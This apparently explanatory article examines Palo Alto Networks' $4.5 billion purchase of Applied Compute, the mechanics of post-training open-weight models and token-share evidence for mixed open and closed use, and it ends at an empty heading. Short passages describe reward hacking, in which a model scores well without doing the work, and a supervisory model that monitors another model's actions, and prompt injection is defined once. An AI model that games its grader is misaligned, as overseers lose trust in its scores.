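# Palo Alto Networks, Applied Compute and the claim that companies will run both open and closed AI models

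## What did Palo Alto Networks agree to buy, and what did it claim?

Palo Alto Networks is a large cybersecurity company based in Santa Clara, California. On 18 November 2026 it agreed to pay $4.5 billion in its own shares for Applied Compute, a startup that helps businesses train and run their own versions of AI models. Palo Alto Networks (2026) presented the deal as a way to bring secure open-weight AI to large companies. Nikesh Arora, its chairman and chief executive, justified the purchase by saying that companies will run a mix of open and closed AI models, and that a security company must train models itself to supervise them well.

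### Open-weight and closed models

The AI models discussed here consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and determine how a model behaves. Other people can download an open-weight model's weights, alter them and run them on machines of their choosing, though the licence may set limits. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Frontier models are the most capable ones available at a given time, and they could in principle be open or closed.

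The difference matters to a business because it determines who controls the model. A customer of a closed model sends its text to machines run by the developer or a cloud partner, and can do little to change the model. A company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and train it further on its own records. This further training, called post-training, is the core of what Applied Compute sells.

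Applied Compute also sells inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers. Providers usually charge for inference by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to take actions over many steps, use tokens quickly because they read and write more text at each step. Arora wants a share of the income from inference. He told analysts that the purchase would help his company "get in the token flow", according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*.

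Palo Alto Networks is itself close to using both kinds of model. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was adopting Vertex AI, the Google platform through which businesses use Google's closed Gemini models, for its own internal work. Within a year, according to what Arora told analysts, the company had also set out to train its own models and had compared nine outside providers that could help. He ranked Applied Compute above the others for its skill in post-training open-weight models, and decided to buy it instead of hiring it. Neither account shows that Palo Alto Networks uses both kinds of model daily yet.

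### The buyer

Palo Alto Networks has more than 70,000 customers, according to Pulse 2.0's *Palo Alto Networks Acquires Console To Expand Agentic Security Capabilities*. They buy protection for their networks and cloud systems, tools for staff who investigate attacks, and identity security, which controls who and what may log in to a system. The company took in $3.44 billion in the quarter ending 31 October 2026, 39% more than a year earlier, according to Riley's *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* (2026).

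Some of that growth came from companies Palo Alto Networks bought. Earlier in 2026 it acquired the identity security company CyberArk for $25 billion, more than five times the price of Applied Compute. A Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Palo Alto Networks Signs $4.5 Billion Deal For Applied Compute* (2026) also lists the $3.35 billion purchase of Chronosphere, which makes software for managing and monitoring cloud systems, and an agreement with the Israeli startup Koi. On 29 May 2026 Palo Alto Networks announced that it had completed its purchase of Portkey, a deal aimed at securing AI agents.

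Arora buys companies often, and $4.5 billion is not an unusual sum for him, but the direction of this deal is less usual. Dina (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* that he told the *Wall Street Journal* the deal meant "venturing outside of cybersecurity".

The company already had a product for protecting AI, called Prisma AIRS. It simulates hacking attempts against a customer's AI application to find weak points, and it blocks attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. Arora called Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history and told analysts that it had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in annual recurring revenue (ARR). ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day, so a customer who subscribes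 at $10,000 a month adds $120,000. The ARR from Prisma AIRS is still small beside the $9.73 billion that the company reports for its newer security products as a whole.

### The startup

Three former OpenAI researchers, Yash Patil, Rhythm Garg and Linden Li, started Applied Compute in May 2025. Applied Compute says Patil was a key member of the team behind Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Garg was a core contributor to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries tasks, its attempts are scored, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Li worked on the computing systems for that kind of training. Their startup applies the same method to the work of ordinary businesses.

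Applied Compute, a San Francisco company, offers a platform that lets customers post-train an open-weight model and run it on computing capacity that scales with demand. The platform includes Shift-1, a router that directs requests among models. The company also sends engineers to work inside customers' teams. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI training and inference infrastructure*, it earns money from both consulting and computing charges. Its customers include the delivery company DoorDash, Microsoft, Cognition, which makes a coding agent, and Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Several of these are technology companies with strong engineering teams and may differ a good deal from the typical buyer of security software.

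Applied Compute's valuation rose very fast. In June 2025, Konrad (2025), in *Scoop*, reported that the company had raised $20 million at a valuation of $100 million before launching anything. About three months after that round, the founders were discussing another at $500 million, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas, in *Ex-OpenAI Trio in Funding Talks at $500 Million Valuation*. In April 2026, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins led an $80 million round that valued the company at $1.3 billion, as its lawyers at Latham & Watkins (2026) announced.

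Applied Compute raised $350 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion in its latest round, in early November 2026, about two weeks before the sale. The investor Elad Gil led the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture arms of Shopify and HubSpot took part. Riley says the company has raised more than $500 million since its founding.

Palo Alto Networks is therefore paying 38% more than investors had paid two weeks earlier, though the investors' $3.25 billion valuation dated from at least early September. Nieva (2026), in *Tre ex ricercatori di OpenAI vogliono rendere l'IA più economica*, reported then that the founders were already seeking $350 million at that valuation. Applied Compute's annualized revenue was about $50 million in August and had passed $100 million by November, so Palo Alto Networks was bidding for a business with about twice the revenue it had when the founders were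 pricing it in late summer.

Riley calls the $100 million annualised recurring revenue, while Dina calls it run-rate revenue. A run rate scales recent revenue up to a full year, so a company that earned $8.4 million last month has a run rate of about $100 million, whether or not its customers come back. Applied Compute earns part of its money from consulting and metered computing, so the figure is best read as a run rate, not as evidence that customers have committed to $100 million of yearly subscriptions. Palo Alto Networks is far larger, and expects revenue of about $14.5 billion in its current financial year.

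### The terms and the timetable

Palo Alto Networks set out the terms in an 8-K, the form US-listed companies use to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), an automated summary of that filing, the $4.5 billion consists of stock priced at $337.16 a share, a 15-day average weighted by the number of shares traded at each price.

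Dividing the purchase price by the share price gives about 13.3 million shares. Palo Alto Networks had 821 million shares outstanding on 11 November, so the purchase adds roughly 1.6% to the total. This dilutes existing shareholders only slightly, and the company pays none of the price in cash.

The sellers will be paid in stock. If the number of shares stays fixed, the value of that payment will rise and fall with Palo Alto Networks' share price until the deal closes, and $4.5 billion is only its value at the average price. The shares rose more than 8% in late trading on the evening of the announcement, but the company published quarterly results that beat analysts' forecasts at the same time, so the rise is not a reliable measure of what investors think of Applied Compute.

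The purchase still needs US antitrust clearance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large merger must notify the federal competition authorities and wait a set period before completing it. Palo Alto Networks expects to close in the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, between the start of February and 30 April 2027. On 21 November, *Palo Alto Networks Buying AI Startup for $4.5 Billion* (Chowdhary, 2026) gave the same price and still described the purchase as agreed but not completed.

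Once the deal closes, Patil will become co-chief AI officer of Palo Alto Networks, and Applied Compute's research team will join him there. Dina reports that Applied Compute will keep serving its current customers while Palo Alto Networks offers the platform to its own. Buyers will be able to use it in public clouds, which rent out shared computing over the internet, or in sovereign clouds, which keep data and control within a chosen country or organisation.

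### Three versions of the hybrid claim

Arora said that "every enterprise is going to run a mix of open and closed models" and that all of those models will need protection. Riley's summary of the company's pitch is milder, saying that corporate AI will be hybrid because "a large share of companies" will run open-weight models tuned to their own data. On the call with analysts, Arora also said that open-weight models now carry more than 60% of token traffic, up from under 5% a year ago. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

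The mild version of the claim is that many companies will use both kinds of model. It can be tested by counting companies, and it would be wrong if, a few years from now, only a small group of technology firms regularly used open-weight models while most large companies used only closed ones. Riley's wording adds the condition that companies tune the models to their own data. This matters for the deal because a company that runs an open-weight model unchanged alongside closed ones uses both kinds but doesn't need post-training.

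Arora's "every" is harder to defend. Read literally, a single large company that uses only closed models refutes it, though that is a harsh standard for a chief executive's statement on the day of a deal. A fairer reading is that nearly all large companies will run both open and closed models. It would count against this reading if a sizeable minority, perhaps one in five, had tried open-weight models and gone back to using only closed ones. Companies that gave up closed models altogether would count against it too.

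Arora's claim also depends on what "run" means. Suppose a bank buys customer-service software that its maker built on an open-weight model. If that counts, almost any company that buys enough software will have a mix of open and closed models without having decided on one, and the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute. Such a mix would also be very little evidence of demand for what Applied Compute sells. A useful test would count only the models that a company chooses and either operates itself or pays someone else to operate.

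The strongest version of the claim is that open-weight models will do most of the work, and the 60% figure is the closest Arora's remarks come to evidence for it. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whose traffic it covers, because developers who pick models through an open marketplace may choose very differently from companies that buy directly from a closed model's developer. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of work, since a cheap model sorting a million old invoices uses far more of them than an expensive model answering one hard legal question. The claim would be wrong if open-weight models stayed below half of all the tokens companies use, including tokens bought directly from closed developers. It would be weaker if open-weight models handled most of the tokens but only a small share of the tasks companies care about.

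None of the volume figures measures how many companies use both open and closed models. If ten companies each sent 100 million tokens a day to open-weight models, and ninety others each sent five million to closed ones, open-weight models would carry about 69% of the traffic even though no company used both. Alternatively, all hundred companies could use both kinds and send 90% of their tokens to closed models.

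The purchase probably makes sense even if only the mild version of the claim is true, provided that companies want to train their models and will pay a security vendor to help. But Arora told analysts that the new business could become bigger than everything Palo Alto Networks does today, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless open-weight models take on a large part of the work.

Arora also told analysts that Palo Alto Networks has to "get in the training business" before it can build a good business in supervising AI. Under his plan, the team that trains a customer's model would also train a supervisory model to monitor the first and flag or stop actions it should not take.

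## How does post-training turn an open-weight model into a company's own?

Post-training starts from an open-weight model that can already write, reason and use software tools. The usual order is to choose a model, build a test, collect examples, fine-tune on them, run reinforcement learning, test again, deploy the result and retrain it on data from its use. Applied Compute has published accounts of two customer projects that followed most of these steps. One produced a model that corrects restaurant menus for DoorDash, and the other a model that finds bugs in code for Cognition.

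### Choosing a base model and building a test

The base model is the open-weight model that a company starts from. Size, speed and licence all matter in choosing one, but the model must also be able to do some of the work already, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows. Applied Compute had to choose a base model for a project with Mercor, a company that sells training data written by professionals. Mercor also runs APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks of the kind that investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers do. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) reports that Applied Compute tested a range of models and chose GLM 4.6, which completed only 3.8% of the tasks at the first attempt. That score was typical of open-weight models at the time, and GLM 4.6 was small enough for quick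 experiments.

The next step is a private evaluation, the company's own test set for judging models on its own work. A public benchmark can show that a model is good with documents in general, but DoorDash needs to know whether the model lists a taco dinner with rice and beans separately from a plate of plain tacos.

The company has to keep its test cases out of the training data, or a high score may only show that the model has memorised them. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of both companies, describes two test sets that Cognition used for its bug finder. The first was a random sample held back from the public code that supplied the training tasks. The second, made up of bugs that Cognition had found in its own code, was harder because that code differed from anything in the training data.

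A good evaluation can also show a company that it doesn't need to train a model. Cognition first tried ready-made models inside the product. According to Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026), only Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.6 was good enough to ship. But it was too slow and expensive for a tool that developers call up with a keystroke. If it had been faster and cheaper, Cognition would have had little reason to train its own model.

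A company also needs to test the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, passes the results back and ends the attempt. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) lists several faults its engineers found in their harness. A slide-editing tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing the harness raised a small Qwen model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. The engineers estimated that a full pass of training on the faulty harness would have raised the score by about as much. A company that repairs its harness and trains its model at the same time can easily mistake gains from the repairs for gains from training.

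### Fine-tuning on examples

With a test in place, the company collects examples of the work done well, such as photographed menus paired with correct listings. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce those answers. A model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a prompt x and a correct answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, fine-tuning lowers this loss:

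L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, based on the prompt and the correct tokens before it. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average, so the mistakes that matter most are those where the model gave the correct token a probability near zero.

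Fine-tuning works well for formats, company terms and fixed procedures, but it covers only the situations in its examples. Sallade and Scharfstein (2026), in *Productionizing self-distillation methods*, an article from Applied Compute, point out that a model working on its own leaves those situations within a few tokens. If every example shows a tool call that succeeds, the model gets no practice in recovering from one that fails.

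Changing every weight in a large model also takes a lot of memory. A low-rank adapter, often shortened to LoRA, needs less because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 builds the change to that matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the company trains 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. Their product is 4,096 by 4,096, and the company adds it to the original matrix to get the tuned model.

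However, a rank-16 adapter can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, which is often enough for a new format or tone but may be too few for a difficult skill. According to *Build your model factory*, Applied Compute offers the more expensive method of training all the weights, even in models that have trillions of them.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning needs no correct answer to copy, only a way to score attempts. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets an advantage:

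advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model tries a task four times and the grader, the program or person that scores the attempts, gives them 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If only one of the four attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and each failure's about −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one.

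If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. *Bringing Capabilities in Distribution via Relevance-Masked Self-Distillation* (Feng and Vaid, 2026) describes this problem at Applied Compute, where customers bring private document formats and old internal software that no public model has seen. A company can avoid it by first fine-tuning the model until it sometimes succeeds. Applied Compute skipped that stage in the Mercor project, where the base model's 3.8% task completion rate was enough to start from.

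Running these attempts at scale is a large engineering job. Modal's *Scaling reinforcement learning at Applied Compute* (2026), a customer story from one of the startup's suppliers, describes thousands of attempts running in parallel, some for hours. Each runs in its own isolated environment, which may imitate a whole business system such as Salesforce or Slack. The chips that run the model are the main expense, and they sit idle when these environments are slow to start.

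### Building a grader

The model learns whatever the grader rewards, so Applied Compute puts much of its work with customers into the grader. DoorDash already had an AI system that turned restaurants' photos and PDFs into structured online menus, but it did poorly on messy menus. According to Applied Compute's *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026), even DoorDash's experts disagreed about how to structure a menu, but they found it much easier to agree on whether a finished menu matched the correct one. The two companies built an automated grader that applied the experts' checks, adjusted it until its scores matched theirs, and used those scores as the reward. Reinforcement learning is well suited to work that is hard to specify but easy to check, and much office work is probably like that.

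Cognition's bug finder needed a more complicated score. Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real, and recall is the share of real bugs that the model reports. The team combined the two in a standard formula:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

P and R are average precision and recall, and β sets the balance between them. Early versions used β = 1, which weights the two equally, and staff who tried those versions saw the model flag many harmless changes as bugs. The team then switched to β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight.

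F measures performance over many tasks, but reinforcement learning has to score one attempt at a time, and averaging the F scores of individual attempts doesn't give the overall F. If one attempt has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and another has the reverse, their F scores at β = 0.5 average 0.69, but F calculated from their average precision and recall is 0.75. The team replaced F with a linear approximation around the starting model's scores, because the average of a linear score over attempts equals the score calculated from their average precision and recall. After rescaling, the reward for each attempt was its recall plus half its precision.

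Recall counts double in this reward, even though the team had just decided to favour precision, probably because the starting model missed so many bugs. At β = 0.5, an extra point of recall raises F twice as much as an extra point of precision when recall is about 35% of precision. If that is the reason for the double weight, the starting model's recall would have been about 0.35 at most, since precision can't exceed 1, and finding more of the missed bugs would have been the quickest way to improve F.

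The team dealt with speed last. Applied Compute published timings of 538 uses by staff, and in about half of them the user did something else within five seconds. The team turned these timings into a penalty that grew with the model's estimated delay. When the team trained for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model tended to become fast and shallow and missed real bugs. Training for accuracy first and adding the penalty in a short second phase worked better.

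Sometimes a model fails to learn because the grading software is faulty. Mercor's engineers first ran a small trial on 32 tasks to check that their model could learn them. The model had much more trouble with tasks in which the grader compared files before and after the attempt. The grader was extracting the files' contents badly, and the tasks became learnable once the engineers replaced that part of it. A longer run with the faulty grader would have wasted far more computing time.

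A model can also find a way to score well without doing the work, a problem known as reward hacking. It is common enough that *Ari, Applied Compute's in-house AI research agent* (Sriram, 2026) gives investigating a hacked grader as an example of a researcher's daily work. Applied Compute uses Ari to search records of attempts for signs of reward hacking, which the scores alone would not reveal.

### What did DoorDash and Cognition get?

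DoorDash tested its new model against its existing system on a large sample of real menus, and human reviewers graded both versions. The share of low-quality menus fell by roughly 30%, and DoorDash now runs the model on all its US menus. Applied Compute, which published the result, calls the low-quality menus "critical menu errors" in its headline but gives no absolute rates, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 7% or from 1% to 0.7%.

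The DoorDash result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training. The new model corrects the old system's output, so the test compared the old system alone with the old system plus a second step. A model without this training might have achieved some of the improvement if given the same job of checking menus, but Applied Compute reports no score for such a model or for a frontier model. The result is good evidence that DoorDash's menus got better, but weaker evidence that DoorDash needed its own model to improve them.

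Cognition's comparison is more useful because it includes a frontier model. Feng and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score. On a test drawn from the same public code as the training tasks, training cut the model's gap to Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.09 to zero. On bugs from Cognition's own code, it cut the gap from 0.49 to 0.29, which still left the model well behind. The tuned model runs about ten times faster, and Cognition has put it into its code editor, Windsurf.

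Both gaps matter to a buyer. The training used public code and none from Windsurf's customers, so the second test shows how a tuned model performs on private material unlike its training data. A company that trains on its own records might come closer to the first result, as long as its future work resembles those records.

### Retraining on what happens in use

People who use a model find faults that its evaluation missed. Cognition's staff noticed that the bug finder kept reporting errors it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The model had no efficient tool for looking up definitions. The team added such tools to both the product and the training environment, then trained the model again.

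Feedback from use is often hard to turn into a reward. A lawyer's corrections to a contract contain a lot of information, but they come as text at particular places in a long document, and the company usually can't rerun the original task. Applied Compute's answer is self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The student has already produced a response. The teacher, usually with the same weights, gets the same prompt plus a hint about what went wrong, and the training software calculates which tokens it would have preferred at each point in that response. For every position, training lowers this quantity:

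Σₖ P_student(k) × log [P_student(k) / P_teacher(k)]

The sum runs over the tokens k that could come next, in practice only the few hundred most likely ones. It is zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities, so training changes the student mainly where the hint made a difference.

In an example from Sallade and Scharfstein, a customer gives an airline's agent a user ID and asks it to cancel all upcoming flights. The model tries to look up a reservation without a reservation number, and the task fails. Given a hint about what the lookup tool requires, the teacher gives more weight to asking the customer than to calling the tool. A second AI model picks out the tokens that are relevant to this mistake, so that training ignores differences in wording, such as "I" for "My".

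The method can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Sallade and Scharfstein describe a case in which the target behaviour improved within ten training steps, but the gains did not carry over to other work because the model had memorised a narrow set of examples or picked up some unrelated habit from the teacher. They also say that getting from fixing known faults to improving a model broadly is an open research problem. Applied Compute makes a bolder claim on its sales page, promising a model that "gets better the more it's used".

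### Does the model forget what it knew?

Training a model for one job can make it worse at others. Feng and Vaid measured this by teaching a small Qwen model a deliberately silly task, writing "pinapple" for "pineapple". They first fine-tuned it on another model's answers, in which the spelling had been changed. Its score fell from 93.3% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 16.6% to 12.5% on a harder set of problems. Its score on one test of general knowledge rose slightly.

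The damage was smaller when Feng and Vaid trained the Qwen model on its own answers with only the spelling changed. Its GSM8K score stayed at 93.0%, which suggests that a model forgets less when its training examples are close to what it would have written anyway. This simple method also beat the self-distillation method they were proposing on their strictest measure, producing the misspelling and nothing else in 84% of answers, against 74%. They treat it as a thought experiment because companies seldom have examples so close to a model's own writing.

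Researchers disagree about how well self-distillation prevents forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) note that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can reduce forgetting, but it needs a reward function, which many tasks lack. They propose self-distillation for this reason. *Denser neq Better*, by contrast, reports that a model trained with a related method specialised faster but still forgot, and could collapse on material unlike its training data.

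Feng and Vaid found a similar problem. When they continued a basic form of self-distillation with an updated teacher, the model began to mention the fruit in 35% of its answers to questions unrelated to food. Their improved version cut this to 6.5%. A company that retrains its model every week should therefore repeat its general tests every week too, since each small update can do damage that doesn't show up in the target score.

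### When does a tuned model match a frontier model?

The clearest successes are on narrow tasks with answers that a program can check. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* reports that open-weight models tuned with GRPO were more accurate than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on two such tasks. In the first, for a global insurance company, the model turned questions into database queries, and the grader ran each query and checked the result. In the second, the model extracted information from legal documents and reasoned about it. Scale AI both trained the models and measured their accuracy, and all three closed models now have stronger successors.

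Mercor's benchmark covers broader work over a longer period. When Richards, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) introduced it, the best of eight general models completed 24.0% of the tasks at the first attempt. In its first project with Mercor, Applied Compute trained GLM 4.6 on 874 tasks by Mercor's experts, none of which appear in the benchmark. The model's score nearly doubled from 3.8%, and its corporate law score tripled. That was a large relative gain from few examples, but the model still scored below 8%, far behind the leading models.

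A second attempt, described in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026), went much better. Applied Compute trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks, and in February 2026 the resulting model, Applied Compute: Small, ranked first in corporate law on APEX-Agents. It completed 26.6% of the legal tasks on the first try and met 54.8% of the grading criteria on average. It ranked fourth by average score across all three professions, while its base model ranked seventeenth. It showed no significant loss of other abilities on two general tests.

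Mercor supplied the training data for this project and runs the benchmark, so it had an interest in a good result. It also tested the base and tuned models with different harnesses. Foody and colleagues say the base model's harness often gives higher scores, which would mean they understated the gain. But Mercor's later repairs show how much a harness can affect a score, and the gain from training alone remains uncertain.

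The tuned model lost its lead in corporate law within seven months. By September 2026, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 67.9% in corporate law, with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 close behind. All three are general models that anyone can rent, and they scored more than ten points above the tuned model's average score from February.

Training a newer open-weight model helped, though not enough to catch up with GPT-6 Astra, a general model. That same month, Mercor reported that training a Qwen model with 397 billion weights on 1,928 examples raised the share of the benchmark's tasks it completed from 16.11% to 27.29%. On a revised version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four of its attempts (Mercor, 2026). The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but solving a task in all four attempts is harder than solving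 it once.

These results support training an open-weight model for a task that is narrow, easy to check and unlikely to change much. The case is stronger when a company also needs speed or low cost, as Cognition did. The results give little support to the idea that an open-weight model trained on broad professional work will stay ahead of the frontier. On its sales page, Applied Compute allows for a model falling behind by inviting customers to swap the base model "as better ones ship".

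A company that changes its base model has to train again, because an adapter or a full set of tuned weights can't be transferred to a different model. It can reuse the examples, the private evaluation and the grader, which are the expensive part. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* puts the chip costs for the final training run of its larger model at under $450,000, while the whole three-month development cost about $40 million. Most of the $40 million went on research and engineering that Thomson Reuters expects to reuse. A company without Thomson Reuters' staff and legal experts would find the first round hard to afford, which is an argument for hiring a firm such as Applied Compute.

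### Owning a model instead of renting one

Patil argued for owning models rather than renting them in a June 2026 conversation with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and said that Applied Compute's customers keep the models it trains for them. The company also promises on its sales page that customers keep the weights, whether they run the training themselves or leave it to Applied Compute's researchers. A customer that rents a closed model can lose access to it if the developer withdraws it or changes the terms, while a customer that has the weights can keep running the same model for as long as the base model's licence allows.

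Patil expects frontier models to remain in use. He told Modal that they "set the floor", while specialised models and a company's own post-training "raise the ceiling". He argues that as general models become more alike, companies will compete through their own evaluations, reward functions and data. This fits the mild version of Arora's claim quite well, since a company could rent a closed model for general work and train an open-weight one for the few tasks that set it apart.

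Nadella has gone further, saying on the podcast All-In that there should be "as many models as firms in the world". In a June 2026 essay, he argued that companies have more to gain from building a "learning loop" on top of models than from picking the best model. Lockwood, in *Satya Nadella*, quotes the essay and objects that it is unclear how such a loop would set one organisation apart from another. Microsoft is a customer of Applied Compute, so Nadella is not a neutral judge of that company's business.

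Lockwood's objection has some merit. If every insurer trains a model to write database queries, they may all end up with much the same model. An advantage would have to come from something competitors can't easily copy, and the training method is a poor candidate now that Mercor has published its full training script. In Mercor's tests, the best single change to the algorithm added 3.9 points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12, and its engineers concluded that the data mattered more. In Databricks' *Custom Models at Scale*, Jonathan Frankle, the company's chief AI scientist, attributes 90% of success in reinforcement learning to data quality. Mercor and Databricks both sell services built around data, which gives them a reason to stress its importance, but DoorDash's experience supports their view, since its grader depended on reviewers who knew what a good menu looked like.

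The weights lose value faster than any other part of a custom model. A better base model can make them obsolete within months, while a well-built grader and a good private evaluation can be reused for several generations of models. A customer that wants to be able to leave Applied Compute, or its new owner, should have a contract that covers the grader and the evaluation as well as the weights.

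## Do companies already run a mix of open and closed models?

Some companies already run both open and closed models. It is hard to tell how many, because most published figures count tokens instead of companies, and the best-known figures come from services built mainly for software developers.

### Where does the 60% figure come from?

Arora gave no source for his figure of more than 60% of token traffic, up from under 5% a year earlier, and did not say whose traffic he meant. On Palo Alto Networks' call with analysts (2026), he called the growth an early sign that companies want sovereignty and control over their AI.

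The closest published match comes from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications and also runs an AI gateway. An AI gateway is software that passes requests to many models through one connection and can log, route or block them. Vercel publishes a monthly index of the traffic through its gateway. The share of tokens going to open-weight models was 7% in December 2025, according to Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, and then rose quickly:

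| Month (2026) | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) give the figures up to July. Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) gives the August figures. It also quotes a LinkedIn post in which Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote that open-weight models had carried 62% of tokens on 22 August, a record for a single day. By 19 October the share had passed 70% for the first time, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

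Vercel's numbers fit Arora's statement fairly well. A 7% share in December could have been under 5% in November. A share above 70% is also "more than 60%", though a chief executive making this case would normally quote the higher number. Arora may have used the August record or a different source.

OpenRouter's figures fit less well. Developers use this marketplace to reach hundreds of models from dozens of providers. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) compiles its daily figures for the ten largest labs. Closed models led by 60% to 40% in March 2026, and by mid-June open-weight models led by the same margin. An open-weight share of 40% in March is hard to reconcile with one below 5% four months earlier. The direction is the same, though, and Gillin notes that eight of the ten most used models in OpenRouter's August ranking were open-weight.

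Vercel's token count probably understates the use of open-weight models on its gateway, because it includes only four developers that serve their own models there (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) and leaves out other open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

This counting rule also weakens Arora's explanation for the growth. The tokens in Vercel's figure go to services run by the models' own developers, all of them Chinese companies. A customer who uses a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's service sends its text to someone else's machines, just as it would with a closed model. The customer could later run the model on its own machines, but the figure doesn't show anyone doing so. The growth is better evidence that customers want cheap tokens than that they want control.

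### What do the gateways leave out?

A gateway can count only the requests that pass through it. If a bank buys access directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, its requests never reach Vercel or OpenRouter. Neither do requests from employees who use a chatbot or coding tool on a subscription. Gateway data therefore makes closed models look less popular than they are.

Other gaps have the opposite effect, because they leave out some use of open models. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers sends nothing through an outside gateway, and neither does a company that pays a specialist host to run one. Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard on the use of open models, calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise" in *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026). He adds that he has not seen the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, break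 down their usage by type of model.

The missing traffic is large. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) puts OpenRouter's volume at about 250 trillion tokens a month, and Vercel describes its own as tens of trillions. Lambert reports that Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, announced in early November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day to customers' customised models alone. At that rate it would serve about 1,200 trillion a month, nearly five times OpenRouter's total.

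The Fireworks figure matters more to this deal than anything from Vercel, because Applied Compute sells customised open-weight models. Fireworks announced the figure itself at its own conference, and a few very large customers could account for most of the tokens. But it shows that at least some customers are running tuned models at great scale, which the popular rankings don't capture.

The companies that do use gateways are also unusual, because a company that has settled on one provider has little need for software that switches between many. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Among the thousands of teams that sent more than 10 million tokens through it in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, Vercel was putting the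 half-life of an AI model at six weeks, and most traffic ran on models less than two months old. A large bank that spends months approving each model is likely to change its mix more slowly.

Much of Vercel's traffic doesn't come from companies' internal work. In April, personal assistants used 40% of the tokens and coding agents 20%, according to Vercel's first index, which based both figures on anonymised routing data (Vercel, 2026). In June, consumer products accounted for 43% of tokens and products sold to businesses for 46%.

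Consumer products also accounted for much of the change. DeepSeek's share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from less than 1% in April to about a quarter in July, while Google's fell from nearly 40% to 11%. Vercel found that this shift was mostly in consumer-facing work, where DeepSeek took most of the share Google lost. One cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens in July. The makers of chat apps were replacing one inexpensive supplier with another, which changed the market but is weak evidence of what an insurer or a manufacturer will do.

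### What do figures from larger companies show?

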